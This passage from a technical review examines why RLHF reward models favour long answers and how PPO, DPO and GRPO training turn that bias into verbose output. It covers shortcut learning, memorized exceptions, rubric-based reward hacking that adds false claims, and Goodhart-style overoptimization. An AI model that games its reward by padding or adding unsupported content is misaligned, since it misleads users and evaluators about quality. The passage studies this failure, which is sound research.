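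Singhal and colleagues suspected that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, has an outsized effect on training. To test this, they trained new reward models on only the examples they describe as low-confidence, about half of the data. The correlation with length fell to 0.31 on Stack but stayed at 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD. When they instead removed the middle of the confidence range, training on the remaining pairs reproduced the original pattern. A small set of easy pairs therefore cannot be the only source of the correlation.

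Their broader hypothesis, that strong length bias arises when reward models fail to find clear features in most of the data, holds up better and agrees with the example above. Adding pairs in which the worse answer belongs to a different prompt, and is therefore easy to recognize, lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy, although these pairs also slightly favor shorter answers. Moving from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter language model did not solve the problem and improved accuracy only marginally.

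Length balancing aims to remove the correlation between length and preference from the training data. If a dataset has more pairs in which the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer than pairs in which it is 20 tokens shorter, Singhal and colleagues discard the surplus. They do this separately for each size of gap, in steps of 10 tokens. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation fell to about zero. Accuracy also fell considerably, and on WebGPT the balanced reward model did worse than the rule of always choosing the longer answer. Some loss was inevitable, because balancing leaves fewer training pairs and removes a cue that helps on held-out pairs. But the balanced model's accuracy of 52.6 percent on WebGPT suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length there, whereas on Stack it could still use other features.

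On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias can be hard to remove even from balanced data. Balancing removes the correlation between length and the label, but not the one between length and content. A reward model that has learned to recognize helpful content will still score longer answers higher if they contain more of it, so part of the 0.62 may be legitimate. Lamparth and colleagues cite a related result from Bu and colleagues, who later found that balancing more than doubled the failure rate on pairs where annotators favored the longer answer.

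Reward models can also favor short answers. Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgments of harmlessness, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Refusing to answer is often the harmless choice, and refusals are short. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ordinary reward models for mathematical reasoning gave clearly lower scores to longer solutions. That comparison mixes different problems, so some of the effect may come from harder problems having longer solutions. The harmlessness result, at least, suggests that the direction of the bias comes from the preference data rather than from a built-in tendency of networks to favor long text.

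### Features that are easy to learn

The example with noisy quality assumes that training finds the best weights, but real networks often rely on an easy feature more than its predictive value justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with two features. The core feature gave the right label 90 percent of the time. The potential shortcut was no more predictive than the core feature, but they made it more available by scaling it up in the input.

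In these experiments, a network's bias is how much more it relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier for the same data would. When both features were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it too much, even though the shortcut was right only 85 percent of the time. The bias grew with network depth and was small in linear networks, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

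They also derived a formula for how the two properties trade off, using a simplified model of a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of $a\mu$, where $a$ is how much the feature is scaled and $\mu$ is the number of standard deviations between the average example of a class and the decision boundary. A feature that is right 80 percent of the time has $\mu = 0.84$, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has $\mu = 0.25$. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the less accurate feature if that feature's scaling is more than 3.3 times as large.

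Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, treat a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make full use of it. In one of their datasets, a single straight cut on the first coordinate separated the two classes, while the classes alternated in five bands along each of the other 49. Each coordinate alone predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the first. Shuffling that coordinate across examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together made no difference.

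Networks still relied only on the simple feature when noise limited its accuracy to 95 percent, even though the complex features predicted the label perfectly. They also stayed highly confident when several complex features indicated a different label, much as Singhal's reward models were confidently wrong about pairs with a short preferred answer.

Starting from a pretrained language model may not stop a reward model from relying on an easier cue such as length, even if the pretrained model can already recognize quality. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) provide evidence for this in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, though only from image classification. They changed one pixel in every training picture, using the same position and color for all pictures of a class. A standard classifier trained on these pictures was right on 16 percent of unaltered test pictures, compared with 94 percent after normal training.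 A network first trained on clean pictures also came to rely on the pixel when they continued its training on the altered ones.

This research adds two points to the example. First, if a network gives an easy feature more than its optimal weight, reward models could exceed the benchmark of 0.5, as those for WebGPT and RLCD did. Second, $s$ need not be a fixed property of the data. A network that has already lowered its loss by using length may gain less from learning a better reading of quality, so training itself could cause part of the noise. In the example, the weight on length falls to zero when the reading of quality is perfect, but a real network might never learn such a reading, or might keep using length alongside it.

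Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* how this can happen even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Each of their 1,000 training examples has 300 coordinates. One is the label itself, another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90 percent of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear model could classify every example using the label coordinate alone. In the test data, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the model classified all of the training examples correctly but fewer than 40 percent of the test examples. Its test accuracy was about 90 percent on examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 percent on the rest.

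The model's reliance on the shortcut comes from the cross-entropy loss, which is also used to train reward models. When a linear model can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent on this loss tends toward the smallest weights that give every example at least a minimum margin. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary, and some examples can have much larger margins than others. Because the shortcut feature has large values, a small weight on it gives most examples the required margin. The model fits the exceptions with small weights on the noise coordinates, which differ from one example to the next. Those weights don't help with new exceptions, so the model falls back on the shortcut.

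This seems to contradict the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear models are almost unbiased. The results probably differ because their datasets did not include hundreds of noise coordinates that a linear model could use to memorize exceptions. Whether a linear model takes a shortcut therefore depends on the other features in the input.

It is harder to say how far this applies to length. None of these experiments measured how available length is to a language model. It is probably very available, since a network can track where an answer ends without understanding the subject, whereas judging a legal argument requires knowing some law. But length is a much weaker predictor than the shortcuts in most of this research. Puli and colleagues' theorem requires exceptions to the shortcut to make up less than a tenth of the data, while exceptions to the length rule make up 37 to 44 percent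 of Singhal's datasets.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) has a similar limitation. It proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature at first if

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1) > \beta^{c}.$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. On WebGPT, where this share is 55.7 percent, length would have to be about nine times as strong a feature as quality, and on RLCD about four times as strong. Such ratios are possible, given how hard quality is to detect, but nobody has measured the strengths. The noisy-quality explanation doesn't need to assume that length is a much stronger feature, so it is more likely to explain most of the effect.

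### Memorized exceptions

If a reward model uses length as its default rule, it should handle exceptions that were in its training data differently from exceptions that were not. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested for this difference on two datasets of human preferences. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries rated answers from 21 language models, which gives 57,900 preference pairs. In the English part of Community Alignment, about 770 people in India and the United States chose among four answers, all from one model, which gives 137,000 pairs.

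For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data. Every pair was in 20 of these subsets and missing from the other 5. They kept each person's pairs together, so that a reward model could not learn someone's taste from one pair and apply it to another. The counterfactual memorization of a pair is the difference that seeing it makes:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

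Suppose someone preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If reward models give that preference a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.3 when not, the pair's counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.6. The models memorized this pair, since the rest of their training data did not lead them to predict the preference. For most pairs in both datasets, both probabilities were high and the difference was small.

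To find out which pairs reward models memorize, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, including its length, emotional tone, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added information about the people and the language models, then trained a small network to predict the memorization measures from the differences between the two answers. They estimated how much each feature contributed using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

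On PRISM and Community Alignment, reward models relied on complexity, a group of measures that includes length, vocabulary and sentence length, about twice as much for held-out pairs as for pairs in the training data. The group's average contribution rose from 0.15 on training pairs to 0.36 on held-out pairs for PRISM, and from 0.10 to 0.20 for Community Alignment. Memorization was low when the preferred answer was longer or more complex and high when it was shorter or simpler, and this effect grew steadily with the size of the difference between the answers.

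So the reward models had memorized many of the exceptions but still applied the rule to unseen pairs. Puli and colleagues produced the same pattern in their linear model. Because of this pattern, a low training loss on pairs with a short preferred answer is no evidence that the reward model has learned when a short answer is better. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the same rule will reward superficial differences during policy training, but they did not train a policy.

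A second analysis used a sparse autoencoder to find features instead of starting from a prepared list. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down another model's internal representations into a small number of features that people can try to interpret. On PRISM, the most memorized pairs had a brief preferred answer, sometimes a single word. Pairs that the reward models ranked correctly whether or not they had trained on them tended to have long, neutral answers that complied fully with the request. On Community Alignment, the autoencoder revealed few clear differences, perhaps because all the answers came from one model.

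Other features mattered more than length in both datasets. On PRISM, the language model that wrote the answer had the strongest influence. The reward models favored answers from certain language models and memorized the cases where people had chosen otherwise. On Community Alignment, pairs from people with at most a secondary education stood out for high memorization. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues could not find a difference in their English or their choice of topics. Compliance behaved much like length. The reward models generalized to answers that did what the user asked but had to memorize preferences for refusals.

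The researchers also found that reward models memorized pairs with a large gap between the two ratings, although these should be easy to learn without memorizing. This is less surprising on PRISM, because the training loss included the size of the gap. But the relationship also appeared on Community Alignment, where people gave no numerical ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the gap from how different people answered the same prompt.

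Reward models relied on length by default in both studies, but the results do not fit together perfectly. Singhal and colleagues' models stayed confidently wrong about many exceptions in the training data, while Verhoeven and colleagues' models learned most of their training pairs. The two groups used different models, datasets and training settings, so they may have observed memorization at different stages.

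The main reward models had one billion parameters, and training adjusted about 2 percent of that number. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment on a smaller scale with a three-billion-parameter model. The memorization measures correlated strongly with the original ones, complexity was again among the most influential groups, and the larger model memorized slightly more. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters. Singhal checked a 13-billion-parameter model but measured only accuracy, so that check doesn't show how much a model of that size memorizes.

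Verhoeven and colleagues may also have seen more memorization than is usual in practice, because they deliberately trained for three epochs. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one epoch, then fell from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment. A reward model trained for only one epoch, as is common, would probably memorize fewer exceptions, but it might still apply the length rule to unseen pairs.

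Attribution by regression is the weakest part of the study. The small network explained between a third and about 60 percent of the variation in the measures, and the estimates for held-out pairs are noisy because each rests on five training runs. Alone, the complexity group explained at most 1 percent of the variation in any measure in either dataset, so its contributions appear only in combination with the other features. How a method divides credit among correlated features is partly a matter of convention. For example, if one of the 21 language models in PRISM wrote both longer and better answers, the data could not fully separate the effect of length from the effect of which model wrote the answer.

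Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations, and that establishing a cause would require changing a reward model's internal representations. It is simpler to change the answers, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) does with math questions, whose answers can be longer or shorter without becoming wrong. The paper uses a language model to make correct answers wordier, averaging 477 words, and tests whether wordiness alone can lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. Citing Hu and colleagues, it also cautions that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, because longer answers often contain more information.

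## How optimization turns reliance on length into longer answers

A reward model that favors length makes answers longer only when a policy is trained on its scores. How much longer they get depends on how optimization converts the reward's weight on length into a change in the text. For the KL-regularized objective, this conversion has an exact form, in which the optimal policy's probability of each answer is proportional to the reference policy's probability times $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$.

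### What the optimum predicts

The following illustration uses invented numbers, close to the weights in the noisiest case of the earlier example. Suppose that quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are independent among the reference policy's answers, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is $r = 0.1\,q + 0.3\,\ell$, and $\beta = 0.1$. Then

$$\pi^*(q,\ell) \;\propto\; e^{-(q^2+\ell^2)/2}\; e^{(0.1q+0.3\ell)/0.1} \;\propto\; e^{-(q-1)^2/2}\; e^{-(\ell-3)^2/2}.$$

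Both distributions keep their shape, but average quality rises by 1 standard deviation and average length by 3. The KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts, which is 5 nats. The average reward rises by $0.1\times 1 + 0.3\times 3 = 1.0$, and length accounts for 0.9 of that.

Length has three times the weight of quality but contributes nine times as much to the gain in reward, because a feature's weight determines both how far optimization moves it and how much reward each unit of movement adds. The average answer is now longer than all but about one in 740 of the reference policy's answers. Quality has improved too, so optimization can make answers better and much longer at the same time.

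A smaller $\beta$ moves the policy further but leaves length's share at 90 percent. Halving $\beta$ doubles both shifts and raises the KL divergence to 20 nats. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Doubling every score would therefore make the optimized answers another 3 standard deviations longer, without changing the ranking of any pair or the accuracy on held-out pairs.

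The illustration omits the reward model's errors in measuring quality, which the earlier example included. In the noisiest case of that example, a typical error changes the score about as much as a typical difference in length does. If these errors are a fixed property of the reward model, the ideal policy would exploit them about as much as it exploits length. But a real policy has to find them first, which may be harder than writing longer answers.

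### Length growth under PPO

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO on their three datasets with the reward models described earlier, using TRL, an open-source training library from the company Hugging Face. Answers became longer on all three:

| Dataset | Mean length before PPO | Mean length after PPO | Gain in reward | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
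| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The figures for WebGPT and Stack probably understate the growth, because the evaluation cut answers off at about 256 tokens. Singhal and colleagues note that the Stack policy tended to write without bound after PPO. The WebGPT policy was limited to 156 tokens during training but averaged 230 when the evaluation allowed more, so it seems to have learned to keep writing until it was cut off.

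The non-length reward gain is the improvement that remains when answers are compared with others of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide, took the difference in average reward within each bucket, and averaged these differences:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

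Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$ from both models together, and $N$ is the total number of answers. If PPO only replaced short answers with long ones of the same kind, the reward within each bucket would stay the same and the non-length gain would be zero, as it nearly was on WebGPT.

This measure has two weaknesses. On WebGPT and Stack, answers from before and after PPO hardly overlap in length, so few buckets contain many of both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. The non-length share was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 57 percent on Stack and 19 percent on RLCD. The measure also attributes to length the effects of anything that accompanies it. If longer answers earned more reward because they covered more of the question, the non-length share would exclude that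 gain.

Some of their sample answers show why this matters. One WebGPT question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups and wrote nothing else. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then explained why the magnet would fail on each of the others. Another question asked why people see black with both eyes closed but "nothing" from one closed eye. The longer answer discussed depth perception, the width of the visual field and ghostly shapes behind the eyelids but did not settle the question.

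At the optimum, if reward and length are jointly normal among the reference policy's answers, the share of the reward gain that comes with length equals the square of their correlation. In the illustration, the correlation is 0.95, so the share is about 90 percent. The correlations between length and score reported earlier imply shares of 52 percent on WebGPT, 30 percent on Stack and 45 percent on RLCD, but the measured shares were higher, at 98, 47 and 73 percent.

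In a rough comparison, PPO relied on length more than the ideal policy would have on all three datasets. One possible reason is that PPO does not reach the optimum in the 150 to 200 steps these runs lasted. Lengthening an answer takes much the same change on every prompt, which is to make the policy less likely to stop. Improving the content takes a different change for each question, and so does exploiting the reward model's errors in scoring quality. PPO would therefore learn the general change first in a short run. If so, optimization adds to the reliance on length both through the squared weight and because length is easy to change.

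### Rewarding length alone

A more direct way to find out how much the learned reward contributes is to replace it. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO again with a reward that depended only on length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and also tried the reward without a KL penalty. As a baseline that needs no training, they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model according to AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, with the mean length in parentheses.

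| Dataset | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length only | PPO, length only, no KL penalty | Longest of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons per cell, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the win rates in the first two columns are practically the same. By this measure, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs produced no more improvement than counting tokens.

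The simulated annotators may favor longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues had warned. Both rewards make answers longer, so a judge with this bias would approve of both policies even if neither had improved. The equal win rates would then reflect the judge more than the reward model, so Singhal and colleagues give more weight to their other measures.

The longest-of-8 baseline partly answers this objection. On WebGPT, its answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons, while those of the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. On RLCD, the baseline's answers were again longer and did worse. A judge that rewarded only length would have reversed both results. On Stack, however, the baseline did about as well as any trained policy, so a preference for length, whether justified or not, could account for the entire improvement there.

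The baseline also counts against a more charitable explanation, that longer answers from the starting model are simply better and a reward for length selects for quality. If that were so, choosing the longest of eight answers would have helped too, but it made little or no difference on WebGPT and RLCD. PPO must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. The easiest ways to lengthen an answer, such as repetition, are unlikely under the reference policy, so the penalty may push the policy toward longer answers that are also more descriptive. Without the penalty, most of the advantage disappeared on RLCD and some of it on WebGPT. But those answers were also much longer, which may itself have counted against them.

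The result therefore shows that a win rate over the starting model is poor evidence that PPO has used anything in the reward models besides length. The reward models may still capture more than length, and on Stack they clearly do, because half of the reward gain there was unrelated to length.

### Holding length down during PPO

If PPO turns a length preference into long answers, one might leave the reward model as it is and restrain PPO. Singhal and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

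- **A stronger KL penalty.** They raised the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values kept training from converging.
- **Reward scaling.** They subtracted a running average from each score and divided by a running standard deviation.
- **A length penalty.** They added $(1 - \text{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $\sigma$ is the running standard deviation of the reward and $N$ is roughly the starting model's average length.
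- **Omitting long answers.** They replaced any answer more than 24 tokens above that average with another answer from the same batch, so that no update encouraged it.

The table gives the mean length in tokens and, in parentheses, the win rate against standard PPO. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
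| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |
| Omitting long answers | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |

Reward scaling on WebGPT was the clearest success. It removed about 100 of the 130 tokens that PPO had added and barely changed the win rate, so those tokens apparently didn't help even with a judge that may favor longer answers. In the other cases, the remedies had larger drawbacks or were less effective, and on RLCD the stronger KL penalty left answers slightly longer than standard PPO did. In every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than under standard PPO.

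Rescaling the reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as changing $\beta$, and subtracting a constant from the reward has no effect. This suggests why a stronger KL penalty or reward scaling cannot do more, since both change how far the policy moves but not which answers the reward favors. Singhal and colleagues found that length accounted for a similarly large share of the reward gain across the remedies they tested.

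A length penalty changes the direction, but it may leave little to optimize. In the illustration, a penalty that exactly cancels the weight on length reduces the achievable gain from 1.0 to 0.1. PPO estimates its updates from noisy samples, and noise can easily hide a signal that weak. Singhal and colleagues interpret the failed runs as a sign of how much PPO had depended on length. But PPO is also sensitive to its settings, so a failed run is weak evidence about why it failed. Lamparth and colleagues later trained successfully with a length penalty under GRPO, though with side effects on accuracy.

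### Length growth under DPO

DPO can also make answers longer, even though it has no separate reward model and, in its usual form, never samples from the policy during training. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using a model of 2.8 billion parameters trained on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2.

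The preferred answers were only 5 and 8 percent longer than the rejected ones, yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. That is a shift of about 2.7 standard deviations for the summaries, whose lengths vary little, and about 1.1 for the dialogues. The shift for the summaries is close to the 3 in the illustration. The answers grew longer as $\beta$ got smaller, which the optimum also predicts.

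On the dialogues, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the model first exploits length, which GPT-4 also favors, and then fails to learn subtler features. This would fit the evidence that networks tend to learn easy features first. But because GPT-4 favors length, its win rates cannot confirm that the early improvement was real.

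A policy can move far from the reference policy without writing longer answers if the objective does not reward length. When Park and colleagues added a term that discounts length to the loss, models trained with a small $\beta$ wrote answers no longer than those of models trained without the term and with a large $\beta$, even though the small-$\beta$ models had a higher KL divergence.

Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO on their datasets. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Each increase was smaller than under PPO. The reward implied by the DPO policy ranked 57 percent of held-out WebGPT pairs correctly, hardly better than always choosing the longer answer.

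Some of the growth in answer length under DPO may come from the loss itself. The implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, sums one term per token, so a longer answer gives the model more terms through which to raise or lower it. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes the optimization sensitive to length regardless of the preference data. Its modified loss shortened answers by 10 to 40 percent while improving performance. This does not show how much of the original length came from the loss, because the modification could also have suppressed a preference for length learned from the data.

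### Length growth without a learned shortcut

Shortcut learning does not explain every case, because answers also grow longer when the reward contains no preference for length learned from data.

One of these is training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. The verifier does not compare answers and is not trained on preference pairs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. Its answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

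They attribute the pattern to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that require a claim to be correct, or something to be absent, carried 8.6 percent. The imbalance is understandable, since listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

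The problem persisted in the medical run with the stronger of two verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three leading models to compare the trained policy with its starting point. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. A bias toward long answers cannot explain the judges' preference for the starting model, because it would have favored the trained policy.

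Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as correlational. Answers that met more presence criteria were longer and made more claims, and no such relationship held for the other criteria, but nobody retrained the policy with the weights changed. If they are right, answers grew longer because the rubric rewarded content and the policy supplied it, not because a model used length as a proxy for quality. "More content is better" could be called a shortcut in a loose sense, but here it was part of the specification, so no model had to learn it from misleading data.

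In the other setting, models train on mathematics problems and often receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, yet their answers still grow longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this growth to the GRPO loss, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage and then divides by the number of tokens. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign of improving reasoning.

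Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one a push of −0.001. Training therefore discourages the long mistake a tenth as strongly per token, even though the reward function penalizes both mistakes equally. Among correct answers, the same division favors the short ones. Because a fixed rule supplies the reward, there is no reward model whose training data the policy could move away from, so the rival explanation does not cover this case either.

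Liu and colleagues removed two divisions from GRPO, the one by length and the one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and called the result Dr. GRPO. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers at first grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had leveled off. Dr. GRPO stopped this later growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO may be useful reasoning.

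Papers disagree about the size of the effect. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that it is greatest on hard questions, where most sampled answers are wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also attributes the effect to wrong answers, and reports that training a related method on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training it on correct ones alone. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect in GRPO "not very significant" because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole answer.

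The arithmetic of GRPO gives some support to this more skeptical view. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so correct and wrong answers have equal total weight in the update, even if only one answer in ten is correct. If both kinds had the same range of lengths, the preference for short correct answers would roughly cancel the preference for long wrong ones. A net effect on length therefore requires some difference between them, such as wrong answers varying more in length. According to *λ-GRPO* (2025), the modified losses in Dr. GRPO and DAPO, another variant, which gives every token in a batch equal weight, only partly reduce the length bias.

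The loss may also account for some of the growth in length that Singhal and colleagues attributed to reward models. Their experiments, which made the reward model the main suspected cause, used the TRL library. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL's, and found that all five divide the loss by answer length, a practice that they say predates GRPO.

Two of the paper's runs limit how much of the lengthening the PPO loss can explain. PPO on the harmlessness reward model, whose scores fell with length, did not make answers longer. On Stack, PPO on the reward model trained on length-balanced data shortened answers from 203 to 148 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred these answers to standard PPO's 57 percent of the time. Presumably all of these runs used the same loss and differed only in the reward, so the loss alone cannot have been enough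 to lengthen answers. Repeating the WebGPT run with a corrected loss would show how many of its 130 additional tokens were due to the reward model.

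## Whether the failure lies inside or outside the training distribution

Singhal and colleagues' experiments trace much of the lengthening to the reward model, but they do not show whether its scores fail inside or outside the training distribution. Under the shortcut explanation, a reward model overvalues length even on answers like those in its training data. Under the rival, off-distribution account, it is fairly reliable on such answers and fails only after optimization has produced answers of a different kind. If the rival account is right, training on fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers should largely fix the problem. But if the reward model learned to favor length from the annotators' labels, fresh comparisons from the same annotators would reproduce the bias.

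### The case for distribution shift

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that learned models usually make meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution, but an agent needs a reward model that is also accurate in situations the agent has never visited. Otherwise the agent has no incentive to try new good behavior or avoid new bad behavior. They reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. If the reward model isn't frozen, people can correct such loopholes as they appear by labeling the agent's behavior throughout training.

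Reward models for text also lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model that compares summaries. It ranked 72.3 percent of English pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.3 percent when the prompts were translated into French, Spanish or German, and to 65.7 percent when the answers were translated instead. The drop for answers is the relevant one, since policy training changes the answers but not the prompts. Inserting, deleting or replacing a few random words in the answers lowered the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence. A policy that drifts gradually would presumably begin early on to produce answers on which the reward model is overconfident.

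However, translating text or scrambling its words is not the same as padding it. The reward model also misranked 27.7 percent of the ordinary English pairs, and translating the answers raised that figure by only 6.6 points.

Park and colleagues explain DPO similarly, linking its verbosity to out-of-distribution bootstrapping. "Bootstrapping" comes from reinforcement learning, where an estimate may be based on other estimates instead of on data. When the trained policy writes its own answer, the preference dataset has no comparison that tests the reward the policy implicitly gives it. If the implicit reward rises with length among the training answers, the policy can extend the trend to much longer answers.

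Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the account in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. They list length, Markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit. They see the core issue as a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes, so that distribution shift worsens its approximation errors. By putting it this way, they concede something to the shortcut explanation, because shift can only worsen errors that already exist.

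### Overoptimization and Goodhart's law

The most detailed measurements behind the off-distribution account come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality at many stages of optimization would take many human judgments, so they used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had six billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that used RLHF. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers that the policy had written before optimization. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

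The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$ as the distance from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gold score well, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

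Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and the formula then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the later loss.

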